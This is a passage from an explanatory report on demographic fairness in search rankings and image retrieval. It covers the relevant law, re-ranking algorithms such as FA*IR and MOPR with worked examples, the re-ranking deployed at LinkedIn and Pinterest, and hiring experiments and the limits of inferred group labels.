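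An organisation may use sensitive data to correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. It can't pass the sensitive data on, and must delete it after correcting the bias. The European Commission had proposed a looser test of necessity, but legislators restored the "strict" one, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The deletion rule seems to suit a one-off repair better than a system that uses people's ethnicity for every query.

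Gender and age are not on the list of sensitive data, so the change matters most for race, where audits now depend heavily on error-prone guesses from names and faces. Article 4a permits such checks but doesn't require them of anyone outside the high-risk category.

### Limits on ranking people by group

Because a ranking of applicants can keep people from getting jobs, discrimination law limits which targets an employer may use. Urchs and colleagues note that common definitions of fairness often require a different threshold for each group, which can conflict with the principle of equal treatment.

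In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bars anyone selecting or referring job applicants from adjusting scores, or using different cut-off scores, on employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress wrote that rule in 1991 with written tests in mind, and it is less clear whether it covers an algorithm's ranking of profiles. An employer who raised every woman's score to reach a 50% target would take a serious legal risk. Advertising more widely or searching more places for candidates changes the pool without altering anyone's score, so it avoids that particular rule.

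EU law is somewhat more permissive. The EU treaties allow measures that help the under-represented sex at work, though the Court of Justice has limited them in several cases. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a preference for women among equally qualified candidates, as long as the employer assessed each candidate individually and could still choose a man because of his particular circumstances. A ranking that used gender only to break near-ties, with a person reviewing each case, would be much closer to the rule accepted in *Marschall* than one that reserved half of the places for women.

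## How can the selection step be changed to show a chosen mix?

A designer can apply a target mix by re-ranking, which means reordering or replacing the candidates without retraining the retriever. Some methods balance how many people from each group appear, others balance how much attention they get, and others only make the results look less alike.

To compare them, suppose a search for "engineer" finds 20 pictures, each of one person, and the page has room for ten. Relevance falls by 0.01 at each rank:

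| Rank by relevance | Relevance | People pictured |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.90–0.83 | Eight men; those at ranks 2, 4 and 6 belong to an ethnic minority |
| 9–10 | 0.82–0.81 | Two women from the majority |
| 11–12 | 0.80–0.79 | Two men from the majority |
| 13–17 | 0.78–0.74 | Five women from the majority |
| 18–20 | 0.73–0.71 | Three women from the minority |

Women make up half of this pool, and the minority makes up 30%. A system that ranks by relevance alone shows eight men followed by two women. Suppose the designer wants the page to match the pool's proportions instead.

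### A minimum at every rank

A quota for a whole list does little for people near the bottom, because a recruiter may stop reading before reaching them. In a January 2017 search for economists on XING, a job platform used mostly in German-speaking countries, women were 27% of the first 40 profiles but only 10% of the first ten. *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) reports this example and proposes an algorithm of the same name that sets a minimum at every rank.

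The minimum comes from a statistical test. Suppose a coin decides who gets each place, with a 50% chance of a woman. The coin would put no women in the first three places 12.5% of the time, and none in the first four 6.25% of the time. At a significance level of 10%, a ranking fails the test if the coin would produce so few women no more than 10% of the time. Three men in a row therefore pass, and four fail. In general, the minimum at rank k is the smallest number m for which

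P(at most m women in k tosses) > α

where α is the significance level and the coin's chance of a woman is the target share. For a 50% target, the minimums for ranks 1 to 10 are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3.

FA\*IR then fills the page from the top. If a woman is needed in the next place to reach the minimum, it takes the most relevant woman left. Otherwise it takes the most relevant person left. In the example pool, women get the fourth, seventh and ninth places, and the man at rank 8 drops off the page.

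A 50% target has therefore produced a page with 30% women. FA\*IR rules out rankings that would be unlikely under the target, a much weaker requirement than meeting it. To guarantee five women out of ten, the designer would have to set the target to 70%. Small groups are not guaranteed any places on a typical first page. With a 10% target, the first member of the group need not appear until rank 22.

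Checking every rank also gives a fair ranking more chances to fail. A ranking made by coin toss, with a 50% chance of a woman at each rank, breaks at least one of the ten minimums 12.9% of the time, not the intended 10%. Zehlike and colleagues correct for this by lowering the significance level of each check. Because the minimums are whole numbers, the correction is coarse on a short list. In this example, as the level falls, the overall failure rate drops from 11.1% straight to 7.5%, skipping 10%. Zehlike and colleagues found no level that gave the intended rate for lists of 40 with a target of 40% or less. *A Note on the Significance Adjustment for FA\*IR with Two Protected Groups* (2020) later improved the correction for very short lists with low targets.

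The coin has a further flaw. Its odds never change, but a real pool runs out. After three men have taken the first three places in the example, women are 10 of the 17 people left, so the chance that a random draw picks a woman has risen to 59%. Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *hyperFA\*IR*, replace the coin with draws from the actual pool, which follow the hypergeometric distribution. They find the corrected significance level by shuffling the pool many times and recording how extreme the shuffles get. The three versions give these minimums for the example:

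| Minimum number of women by rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FA\*IR before correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| FA\*IR after correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| hyperFA\*IR after correction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The newer hypergeometric test still requires only three women, but it requires them to be higher in the ranking. The two tests differ noticeably only when the page shows more than about a tenth of the pool, so the change matters for a shortlist of job applicants but hardly at all for an image search over millions of pictures. The hypergeometric test can also detect skews at the bottom of a ranking. In one set of university records ranked by grades, all the women appeared in roughly the top 70%, with only men below them. The hypergeometric test found that this order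 differed significantly from a random one, but the coin test did not.

FA\*IR usually reduces relevance only slightly on average. In one test, Zehlike and colleagues ranked the 1,000 people whom a US risk tool rated least likely to reoffend. With a 50% target, African Americans' share rose from 25% to 46%, and the ranking kept 98.6% of its original quality on a standard score that gives more weight to people near the top. But the person worst affected by the change fell 319 places, a loss that the average does not show. The method needs only a target and one group label per person. The 2017 version handles only one group, so in the example it could raise the share of women or of the minority, but not both.

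### From places to attention

Two women in the last two places on a page get less exposure than their number suggests. A common convention gives rank r an exposure of

exposure(r) = 1 / log₂(1 + r)

The top place is then worth 1, the second 0.63, the fifth 0.39 and the tenth 0.29. The ten places together are worth 4.54. Ranking the example page by relevance alone puts women in ninth and tenth place, which gives them 20% of the places but only 13% of the exposure. FA\*IR with its correction gives them 30% of the places and 22% of the exposure. The formula is only a rough model of attention, particularly for a grid of pictures, and a company can replace it with measurements from its own users.

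In *Towards FairRAG*, Tikoo (2026) found the same gap between places and exposure in retrieval-augmented generation. Tikoo used 4,800 Wikipedia biographies, half of them of women, and gave GPT-4o mini five at a time to answer questions about leading people in a field. Ordinary retrieval gave women 12.5% of the exposure. Choosing roughly equal numbers of women and men raised this only to 29%. If two women took the last two of five places, they would have 28% of the exposure, so the women were probably near the bottom of many lists.

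Tikoo's own method tracks exposure while it builds the list and favours whichever group is behind. It gave women 52% of the exposure, but the share of biographies that the model cited correctly from its documents dropped from 86.5% to 61%. Selecting equal numbers from each group had caused no such drop (87.5%). Tikoo thinks the exposure method promoted less relevant documents. The test used only one model and 80 trials per method, so the loss may be larger or smaller in other systems.

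### Randomised rankings

Small differences in relevance can lead to large differences in exposure. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, illustrate this with six job applicants. Three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. The average gap is only 0.03, but a ranking by relevance puts all the men first, and by the paper's formula the women get 45% less exposure than the men. (Its text says 30%.)

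No single order of six people can divide exposure exactly as the designer wants, so Singh and Joachims let the order vary from one search to the next. Their method works in three steps:

1. For each person i and rank j, it chooses a probability Pᵢⱼ that the person appears there. It picks the probabilities that make Σ uᵢ · Pᵢⱼ · vⱼ as large as possible, where uᵢ is the person's relevance and vⱼ the exposure at rank j, while giving women and men the same average exposure.
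2. It converts these probabilities into a few complete rankings, each with its own chance of appearing. For the six applicants, two rankings are enough.
3. For each search, it draws one of the rankings.

A simple version for the engineers alternates five men and five women and tosses a coin to decide whether a man or a woman comes first. Women get about 45% of the exposure when a man comes first and about 55% when a woman does, which averages to 50% over many searches.

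A quota can control the mix on every page, whereas a randomised ranking can control only the average over many pages. The average may be what matters for a job applicant, because many employers search, but a viewer's beliefs depend on the pages that viewer sees. Singh and Joachims suggest showing each user the same order whenever they repeat a query, which is less confusing but means that some users would always see the less balanced version. Randomness alone also does not improve balance. When Tikoo tested a ranker that shuffled documents of similar relevance without a gender target, women's exposure was 9.4%, no better than with ordinary retrieval.

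Equal exposure lowered the ranking's relevance score by only 0.4%, because the six applicants were almost equally relevant. If the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the same rule would lower it by about a fifth, since the rule ignores relevance when it divides exposure between the groups.

Singh and Joachims therefore offer a second rule, which makes each group's exposure proportional to its average relevance. In the pool of engineers, women's average relevance is 0.759 and men's is 0.851, so women would get 47% of the exposure. This rule can't always be met. With three men and three women, no order can give the men more than 1.82 times the women's exposure, so if the men are three times as relevant, the system can meet the rule only by adding people from neither group. The rule also assumes that the relevance scores are right. As Singh and Joachims point out, a gap of 0.03 could come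 from 3% of employers being biased against women, and a rule based on those scores would carry some of that bias into the exposure.

### Making the results look different

Search engines already had a way to avoid ten nearly identical results, long before researchers worked on fair rankings. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein proposed in 1998, picks one item at a time and penalises anything too similar to what it has already picked:

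score = λ · relevance − (1 − λ) · similarity to the closest item already chosen

The designer sets λ between 0 and 1, and at 1 only relevance counts. MMR needs no group labels, which is an advantage where a company can't lawfully or reliably label people. However, it treats all visual differences alike, and gender may be one of the smaller ones.

Suppose the first picture chosen shows a man at a desk, and λ is 0.7. The similarities here are invented:

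| Candidate | Relevance | Similarity to the first picture | MMR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another man at a desk | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.338 |
| A man on a bridge | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.496 |
| A woman at a desk | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.334 |

MMR picks the man on the bridge, and the woman comes last. The page gains a new background and still shows only men.

Oesterling and colleagues found a similar pattern in real pictures. They searched UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, for ten occupations and took 50 pictures for each. MMR raised women's share only from 32% to 35%, and white people's share rose from 38% to 45%. The test used embeddings from CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same space. The researchers had wanted to use PATHS, an embedding that Google researchers designed to capture differences between people, but its code wasn't public. MMR might do much better with such an embedding.

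### When two balanced totals leave a group out

Return to the 20 engineers, and suppose the designer sets two targets, five women and three members of the minority. The most relevant page that meets both is this one:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Majority | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

Both totals match the pool exactly, but no minority women appear, although they make up 15% of the pool. Minority men have high relevance scores and minority women have the lowest, so choosing only men fills the three minority places with the least loss of relevance.

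A designer could set a target for each combination, but as described earlier, the number of combinations soon exceeds the number of places. Multi-Group Proportional Representation (MPR), the measure that Oesterling and colleagues propose, instead looks for the worst gap among many groups at once:

MPR = max over c of | average of c in the results − average of c in the reference |

Here, c is a rule that gives each picture a number, such as 1 for a minority woman and 0 for anyone else. (The paper uses 1 and −1, which doubles each gap.) The reference is a dataset with the mix the designer wants, which replaces a long list of targets. If the designer includes only the rules for "woman" and "minority", the page above has an MPR of 0. If the designer adds the four combinations, its MPR is 0.15. The MPR therefore depends on which rules are included, and an MPR of 0 doesn't show whether the mix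 is right for groups that none of the rules can pick out.

### How MOPR fills the page

Oesterling and colleagues also built an algorithm, MOPR, that finds relevant results while keeping MPR below a limit. It doesn't start with every group. It finds the worst gap, adds a constraint to close it, and tries again. With the pool of engineers as its own reference and a limit of 5 percentage points, it would go through these steps:

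1. It takes the ten most relevant pictures. Women are 20% of them and 50% of the reference, and this gap of 30 points is the largest.
2. It takes the ten most relevant pictures that include five women. These are the top five men and the top five women. The largest gap is now 15 points, because minority women are missing and majority women are over-represented by the same amount.
3. It adds a constraint for minority women. The woman at rank 18 replaces the woman at rank 15. No gap is larger than 5 points, so MOPR stops.

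In a real collection, MOPR trains a simple model to tell the selected pictures from the reference pictures, and whatever best separates the two sets is the worst gap. To save time, the algorithm lets pictures be partly selected while it works, then rounds to whole pictures at the end. The rounding worked well in most of the tests but can miss the target when the limit is very strict.

In the UTKFace test, the reference had equal numbers of women and men and equal numbers from five racial categories, so each of the ten combined groups should have made up 10% of the results. The last column shows how similar the pictures were to the query, relative to an ordinary search. The methods in the last two rows change the search itself, as explained below.

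| Method | Women | "Other" racial category | Smallest combined group | Similarity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 32% | 3% | 1.4% | 100% |
| MOPR | 50% | 20% | 7.0% | 90% |
| MMR | 35% | 6% | 2.6% | 80% |
| Post-hoc balancing | 41% | 3% | 1.2% | 94% |
| CLIP-clip | 39% | 5% | 1.8% | 78% |
| DebiasCLIP | 51% | 8% | 3.8% | 85% |

MOPR matched the totals for gender and race exactly and kept more similarity than every other method except post-hoc balancing. It did not fully balance the combined groups, which ranged from 7% to 13%, because these results use linear rules. A linear rule adds one number for a person's gender to another for their race, so it is satisfied whenever both totals are right, as they are in the small table of engineers. With decision trees, which can pick out "women who are Asian", the combined groups ranged from 8.8% to 11%. A designer who cares about combined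 groups should therefore choose rules that can represent them.

The comparison also favours MOPR because the researchers chose each method's settings to minimise MPR, the quantity MOPR was built to reduce, while the other methods had narrower aims. MOPR was still much faster than MMR, taking under two seconds to pick 50 pictures, compared with about four and a half minutes.

MOPR's main weakness is its need for labels and a suitable reference. In other tests, the researchers used FairFace, a collection of faces that its creators balanced by race, gender and age. The reference for each query was the 10,000 FairFace pictures that CLIP placed closest to it, so if CLIP associates programmers with men, the reference for "programmer" will be skewed toward men. On two collections without full labels, the researchers had to predict race or age from the embeddings, and noticeable gaps remained, which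 they suspect the predictions caused.

MPR also gives every place equal weight. If the engineers that MOPR selects appear in order of relevance, the five women take the last five places and get 35% of the exposure. The TREC Fair Ranking Track, an evaluation exercise for search researchers, dealt with this by measuring exposure for each combination of gender and location. The track treated people with unknown labels as a separate group, or left out documents where a label was entirely unknown (Mousavian, Aliannejadi and colleagues, *Towards Fair Rankings*, 2025). A designer can also combine methods, for example by using MOPR to choose the ten people and then alternating women and men.

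### Balancing with predicted labels

Most image collections don't record who is in the pictures. *Mitigating Test-Time Bias for Fair Image Retrieval* (Kong, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) proposes post-hoc balancing, which uses a classifier to predict each person's gender and then balances the selection using those predictions. At each step it compares the most relevant remaining pair of one woman and one man with the most relevant remaining picture that has no gender label, and adds whichever is more relevant. Cartoon characters and people with covered faces or bodies can go unlabelled. For the engineers, this method would select the top five men and the top five women, but no minority women.

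The method is fast and works with any embedding, but as Kong and colleagues acknowledge, the balance depends on the accuracy of the predictions. The rarer the group, the more errors distort the balance. Suppose women are 10% of a collection, and the classifier mislabels 10% of women and 10% of men. Of every 1,000 pictures, it labels 90 women correctly and also labels 90 men as women. On a page balanced using these labels, half of the pictures labelled as women would show men, and only about 26% of all the pictures would show women. A company that checked the page with the same classifier would measure 50% women and miss the error.

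In the UTKFace test, post-hoc balancing produced a selection that was 41% women. Oesterling and colleagues describe this as balanced by gender, which overstates the result. Classification errors and unlabelled pictures could both explain the shortfall. The method barely changed the racial mix because it had no racial target.

Text must be labelled too, and the usual method, counting gendered words, can mislabel it. Mousavian and colleagues give the example of a passage about a boy whose mother brought him to a clinic. It contains "his" and "her", so a word count classes it as neutral, although the patient is male. They instead had language models label passages as male, female or neutral, then used the labels in a new measure of exposure. Its results matched human judgements more closely than those of earlier measures, with a gain of 58.77% on one collection and 18.51% on another. The measure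 doesn't correct the skew in a ranking, but a re-ranker could use the same labels to do so.

### Removing gender from the embedding

Two of the methods in the UTKFace table change the search itself instead of counting who appears. CLIP-clip measures how much gender information each number in an embedding carries, then deletes the numbers that carry the most from both the query and picture embeddings. Deleting more numbers removes more gender information but also more of the other information they encode. DebiasCLIP adds a few learned tokens to the start of each query. Its developers trained these tokens against a second model, which was trained to predict gender, until that model could no longer predict it well.

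Both methods need group labels during development but not when someone searches, so the search engine doesn't have to classify anybody. However, they don't control the mix of results. If gender has no influence on a ranking, the results will tend to have the same mix as the collection. A page of ten results would include about five women for the 20 engineers, and about one for an archive with 10% women. Removing gender from the embedding can therefore at best meet the target of matching the records.

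In the UTKFace test, DebiasCLIP came second to MOPR on gender balance, with 51% women, but white people still made up 40% of its results. CLIP-clip reached only 39% women and lost the most similarity of any method.

### What balance costs in relevance

The table shows what the re-ranking methods do to the ten engineers on the page:

| Method | Women | Women's exposure | Minority women | Average relevance |
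|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance alone | 2 | 13% | 0 | 0.855 |
| FA\*IR, corrected | 3 | 22% | 0 | 0.850 |
| hyperFA\*IR, corrected | 3 | 24% | 0 | 0.850 |
| Alternating, random start | 5 | 50% on average | 0 | 0.834 |
| Separate targets for gender and minority | 5 | 35% | 0 | 0.833 |
| MOPR | 5 | 35% | 1 | 0.831 |

Including a minority woman lowers average relevance very little once the page is balanced by gender. Going from the first row to the last lowers it by less than 3%, though this figure depends on the invented scores, which are close together.

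This measurement can also overstate the loss of relevance, because the relevance scores come from the same system that ranked the women lower. If an embedding places "engineer" closer to men, every picture of a woman engineer that replaces a picture of a man counts as a loss of relevance, even though both people are engineers. A fairer test is to check whether the people shown have the occupation. Oesterling and colleagues did this with pictures labelled by occupation, and MOPR's accuracy was similar to that of the other methods at the same level of balance.

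Showing a chosen mix sometimes makes the results worse. If a collection has only two good pictures of women engineers, a page that must show five women will include three poor pictures or three women who aren't engineers. Retrieving more candidates before re-ranking can help. If the search had stopped after 17 engineers, no re-ranking method could have shown a woman from the minority. Oesterling and colleagues started with 10,000 candidates to fill 50 places.

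## What have these remedies achieved in use, and what do they leave unchanged?

LinkedIn and Pinterest have re-ranked results for millions of people. Both report that many more searches then showed the mix they wanted, and that people generally used the services at least as much as before. Both companies measured their own systems, and their figures are little help in judging what happened to the people shown. Experiments on mock hiring provide some of that missing evidence.

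### LinkedIn's searches for candidates

Employers pay to search for candidates on LinkedIn Recruiter. According to MIT Technology Review's *LinkedIn's job-matching AI was biased. The company's solution?* (2021), LinkedIn discovered years earlier that its matching algorithms referred more men than women for open jobs. The algorithms ranked candidates partly by how likely they were to apply or to answer a recruiter, and men often pursue new jobs more aggressively than women.

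*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes the remedy, which sets the target for each search as the mix of women and men among all members who meet the recruiter's criteria. At every rank, each gender must have at least its share of the places so far, rounded down. This is stricter than FA\*IR. For the earlier pool of 20 engineers, half of them women, it would alternate men and women from the top, so the first ten would include five women instead of three.

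In 2018, LinkedIn tested the method for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, giving re-ranked results to a random half. The share of searches that met the minimum at every rank rose from 33% to 95%. In the first 100 results, the worse-off gender had about 77% of its target share under the ordinary ranking and 99% after re-ranking. In a pool with 30% women, a change of that size would raise the number of women in the first 100 places from about 23 to about 30. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates accepted did not change significantly. LinkedIn then extended the method to all LinkedIn Recruiter users, as the publication Recruiter reported that November in *LinkedIn launches gender diversity insights in products* (2018).

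The gains in representation mostly confirm that the software worked as designed, because the test measured whether the lists met the same minimums that the algorithm enforces. The steady number of messages is more informative, since recruiters could have sent fewer once the lists changed. But Geyik and colleagues report only totals, which would look the same whether recruiters wrote to more women and fewer men or to much the same people as before.

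### An outside audit of LinkedIn

Years later, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025), in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, collected data on about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches made in New York between December 2024 and May 2025. They inferred gender mainly from first names, and their labels agreed with hand labels in 95% of the cases they checked. In almost all the searches for which they could retrieve nearly the whole list, women had less than their share of the first 25 places, but the gap had nearly vanished by about the 75th place.

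This doesn't prove that LinkedIn stopped re-ranking. Behzad and colleagues used Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version that hides the details of people too far from the searcher's network, and LinkedIn may have changed its system since it published the method. The published rule also permits a small gap. If men have the higher scores, women can be almost one person short of their target share at every rank, which is nearly 10 percentage points at rank 10 but only about 1 point at rank 75. Rounding could explain part of the pattern. Whatever the cause, the gap falls on the first page, which recruiters are most likely to read.

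LinkedIn has also added a tool that leaves the decision to recruiters. *Corporate America is still too male* (Thier, 2022) reported that LinkedIn had launched "Diversity Nudges", which alert recruiters when one gender dominates a pool of candidates. The nudges also recommend ways to widen the search, according to SHRM, an association for human resources professionals. Behzad and colleagues did not see a nudge in any of their searches.

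### Skin tones on Pinterest

Pinterest diversifies its fashion and beauty results by skin tone. *Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja and colleagues, 2023) reports randomised tests that the company ran between 2020 and 2023, each for at least three weeks. Software sorts pictures into ranges of skin tone. The main measure is the share of requests for which every range appears among the first ten pictures that show skin.

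| Part of the site | Change tested | Requests showing every range | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2020 | Take a picture from each range in turn | +250% | Positive |
| Search, 2022 | Also fetch more varied candidates | +14% | Positive |
| Related products, 2020 | Take a picture from each range in turn | +270% | Neutral |
| Related products, 2022 | Weigh variety against relevance instead | Small decrease | Clicks and saves up by over 5% |
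| New users' home page, 2021 | Take a picture from each range in turn | +650% | Neutral |

Silva and colleagues don't give the starting points for these percentages, so we don't know how many searches and home pages still don't show every range. A rise of 250% means three and a half times as many requests, which could be a change from 2% to 7% or from 20% to 70%. Because the final share can't exceed 100%, at most 29% of the searches and 13% of the new users' home pages showed every range at the start.

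The measure is also lenient, since a page with seven light-skinned people and one from each of three darker ranges scores the same as an even mix. However, in the 2020 test on related products, the pictures that people clicked on or saved became more varied in skin tone, as did the pictures displayed.

### Does showing more women lead to more being chosen?

On a hiring site, a remedy matters mainly if it changes whom employers choose. In *What You See Is What You Get?*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed more than 4,900 online participants eight short biographies of candidates for one of 14 jobs, and asked them to rank the four they would recommend to a friend. They assigned women's and men's names to the biographies at random, so neither gender had better qualifications on average. Women made up 25%, 50% or 75% of the main lists.

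For most jobs, the choices reflected the share of women on the list. When half of the candidates were women, women received 50% of the recommendations for plumbers and 53% of those for software engineers, although they make up 3.5% of plumbers and 19% of software engineers in the United States. With 100 participants per list, chance could move these figures by about four points. In seven of the 14 jobs, including these two, the choices also matched the makeup of the lists with 25% and 75% women.

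Four jobs were exceptions. When the lists were balanced, participants gave women 60% of their recommendations for obstetrician-gynaecologist and 58% for nanny, but 45% for dermatologist and 47% for urologist. The preference for women in the first two jobs came mainly from women participants, and showing more women for those jobs did not remove it.

Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested LinkedIn's algorithm with 1,079 participants and real candidates from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. Each list had seven men and three women, and the algorithm moved the women up to second, fourth and sixth place. Participants then picked four candidates in order of preference:

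| Job | Women among first choices, before and after | Women among all four choices, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3% → 27.7% | 23.3% → 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% → 28.7% | 29.9% → 32.4% |
| Shopping | 20.7% → 27.8% | 28.5% → 32.9% |

Re-ranking therefore greatly changed who came first but had little effect on who was chosen at all. Across each participant's four choices, it added one woman for every five to ten participants. Peng and colleagues had replaced men on the list with women, whereas this study only reordered the same ten people. An employer with one vacancy might well choose someone different after re-ranking, but one drawing up a shortlist of four would choose mostly the same people.

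Sühr and colleagues conclude that re-ranking helps less where employers persistently prefer one gender, and give moving assistance as an example. Their results only partly support this. Women's share of all four choices stayed lowest in that job, but their share of first choices rose the most there.

The effect of re-ranking also seems to depend on the candidates' records. When women's records resembled men's, re-ranking raised women's share of the four choices by an average of 6.7 points across the three jobs. The gain was 4.2 points when the men had completed many more tasks. It was 1.3 points when the women had the better records, because participants were already giving women about 46% of their choices.

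These gains are probably larger than a typical search would produce. The researchers chose lists that placed most of the women in the bottom half, and just shuffling the candidates produced over half of the gain in first choices. The participants were also online workers with little at stake, and some wrote that they had tried to balance women and men.

### When the pool is too small

Re-ranking can change the order in which candidates appear, but it can't add people who are not among them. Suppose 200 people qualify for a job, 20 of them women, and each page of results shows 25. A site that aimed for equal numbers could show 12 women on the first page and the other eight on the second, leaving six pages of men. A site that kept each page in proportion to the pool, as LinkedIn's method does, would show two or three women on every page. The first approach helps women more if recruiters stop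 reading early.

The shortage can also arise during retrieval. If a picture search fetches 20 pictures of engineers at random from a collection in which 10% show women, it has about a 4% chance of finding the five women needed for a balanced page of ten. Fetching 100 raises the chance to about 98%, as long as the extra pictures are relevant. Chatbots face a similar shortage, and they give more wrong names when users ask for balanced lists.

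Silva and colleagues write that neither retrieval nor ranking can correct a lack of representation in the collection. Fetching more varied candidates also doesn't guarantee more varied final results. In a later test on related products, doing so raised the diversity measure by 8% for the fetched pictures but by only about 1% for the final results.

### When the labels are wrong

LinkedIn knows the race or ethnicity of only about 6% of its US members, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026). A company with such gaps could guess the missing data from names or faces, but re-ranking with wrong guesses can hurt the people it is meant to help. If the software labels a highly ranked White man as Hispanic, he counts towards the Hispanic target, while a Hispanic man labelled as White gets no help.

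In *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference*, Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson (2021) tested an algorithm from LinkedIn's 2019 paper on a ranking of 3,251 chess players. They compared its results using inferred labels with its results using the players' stated gender and the race that crowd workers perceived in their photographs. One tool, which guesses race from names, labelled 17 White and Asian men as Hispanic and three Hispanic men as White. Re-ranking with its guesses left Hispanic men less well represented than in the original list and made the ranking less fair overall.

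Errors in gender labels also did harm. When software labelled high-scoring men as women, the algorithm counted them towards the number of women near the top and moved actual women up less. The standard score for ranking quality was nearly the same with correct and incorrect labels, so a company that tracked only that score would miss the problem.

The harm varied between lists. In the list of 1,115 equestrians, rankings made with inferred labels were much closer to those made with the better labels, though some groups were still disadvantaged. Ghosh and colleagues advise against using inferred labels in fair ranking unless they are extremely accurate.

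A ranking system can also use the probability that someone belongs to each group instead of a single label. *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes* takes this approach, according to *Predictive Uncertainty-based Bias Mitigation in Ranking* (2023). Ghosh and colleagues had already warned that such methods can guarantee fairness only on average over many rankings, and that their designers may not know the true error rates. Fairness on average may be enough for a dating site, but it may not protect an applicant who has only one chance at a particular job.

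In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023) explain that the company can allow for known noise in group labels when it measures a gap as an average over many members. They reject using such labels to correct the gap, because a correction changes individuals' scores and they know the labels are wrong for some people.

### What a balanced list can still get wrong

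Pinterest measures whether each skin tone appears, and LinkedIn measures how many places each group gets in the results. Neither measures how people are portrayed, so a page that met either target could still show one group in stereotyped roles, as Google's pictures of women construction workers did.

On a hiring site, the reviews and ratings beside each name can also be biased. Sühr and colleagues cite research on TaskRabbit that found that women had fewer reviews than men with equivalent experience, and that Black workers received worse ratings. Re-ranking moves people up the page but leaves their reviews and ratings unchanged. In the mock hiring experiment, participants preferred candidates with better reviews and more completed tasks, so biased reviews could still affect choices after re-ranking.

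### Repairs further upstream

Geyik and colleagues chose re-ranking over changes to the training data or the model for practical reasons. It works with any model, can run after LinkedIn's other rules for a list, and requires few changes to existing software. They describe it as a "fail-safe" that can complement upstream repairs. A rough comparison explains why a company might start there:

| Remedy | When results change | What it reaches | How to reverse it | Who must act |
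|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-ranking | Once the platform switches it on | One platform's lists | Switch it off | The platform |
| Adding to the record | Gradually, often over years | Any system that uses the updated record | Remove the additions | Editors, journalists and historians |
| Rebalancing training data | After the next training run | Products that use the new model | Restore the old model | The model's developer |
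| Changing the model or embedding | After adjustment and testing | Products that use the new version | Restore the old version | The model's developer |

Women's share of English Wikipedia's biographies has risen by about five percentage points in the 11 years since Women in Red began, while LinkedIn changed its search results within weeks by re-ranking them. But every search engine and language model that draws on Wikipedia can use the new biographies. LinkedIn's re-ranking affects only LinkedIn's own results, and would stop affecting them if the company turned it off.

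Few studies test two of these remedies on the same system. In the face-search test in the previous section, re-ranking and one of the changes to the search itself both balanced the results between women and men, but only re-ranking also balanced them by race.

LinkedIn made a similar comparison for a working product, People Also Viewed, which recommends profiles to users. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues found that the model scored women too low, because women made more connections than men with the same score. Women made up about 45% of the recommended members, so a shortage of women in the data was not an obvious cause. The team tried many methods that did not need members' gender at prediction time, such as different features and fairness constraints during training, but ultimately chose a correction that uses gender. This is evidence from a single product that roughly balanced data may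 not be enough. Unlike re-ranking to a target, the correction makes scores equally accurate for women and men without setting the mix on the page.

Selecting which results to show can also improve the next model's training data. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues suggest using a small proportion of sessions, such as 5%, to show people who may be qualified but about whom the model has little evidence. If users respond well, their responses enter the training data, and the model learns to rank such people higher without further intervention. In their hypothetical example, recommendations start at 75% men and 25% women and end at 54% and 46%. The music simulation described earlier produced a similar effect with artificial listeners. Silva and colleagues leave to future work whether diversified results have improved Pinterest's own training data.
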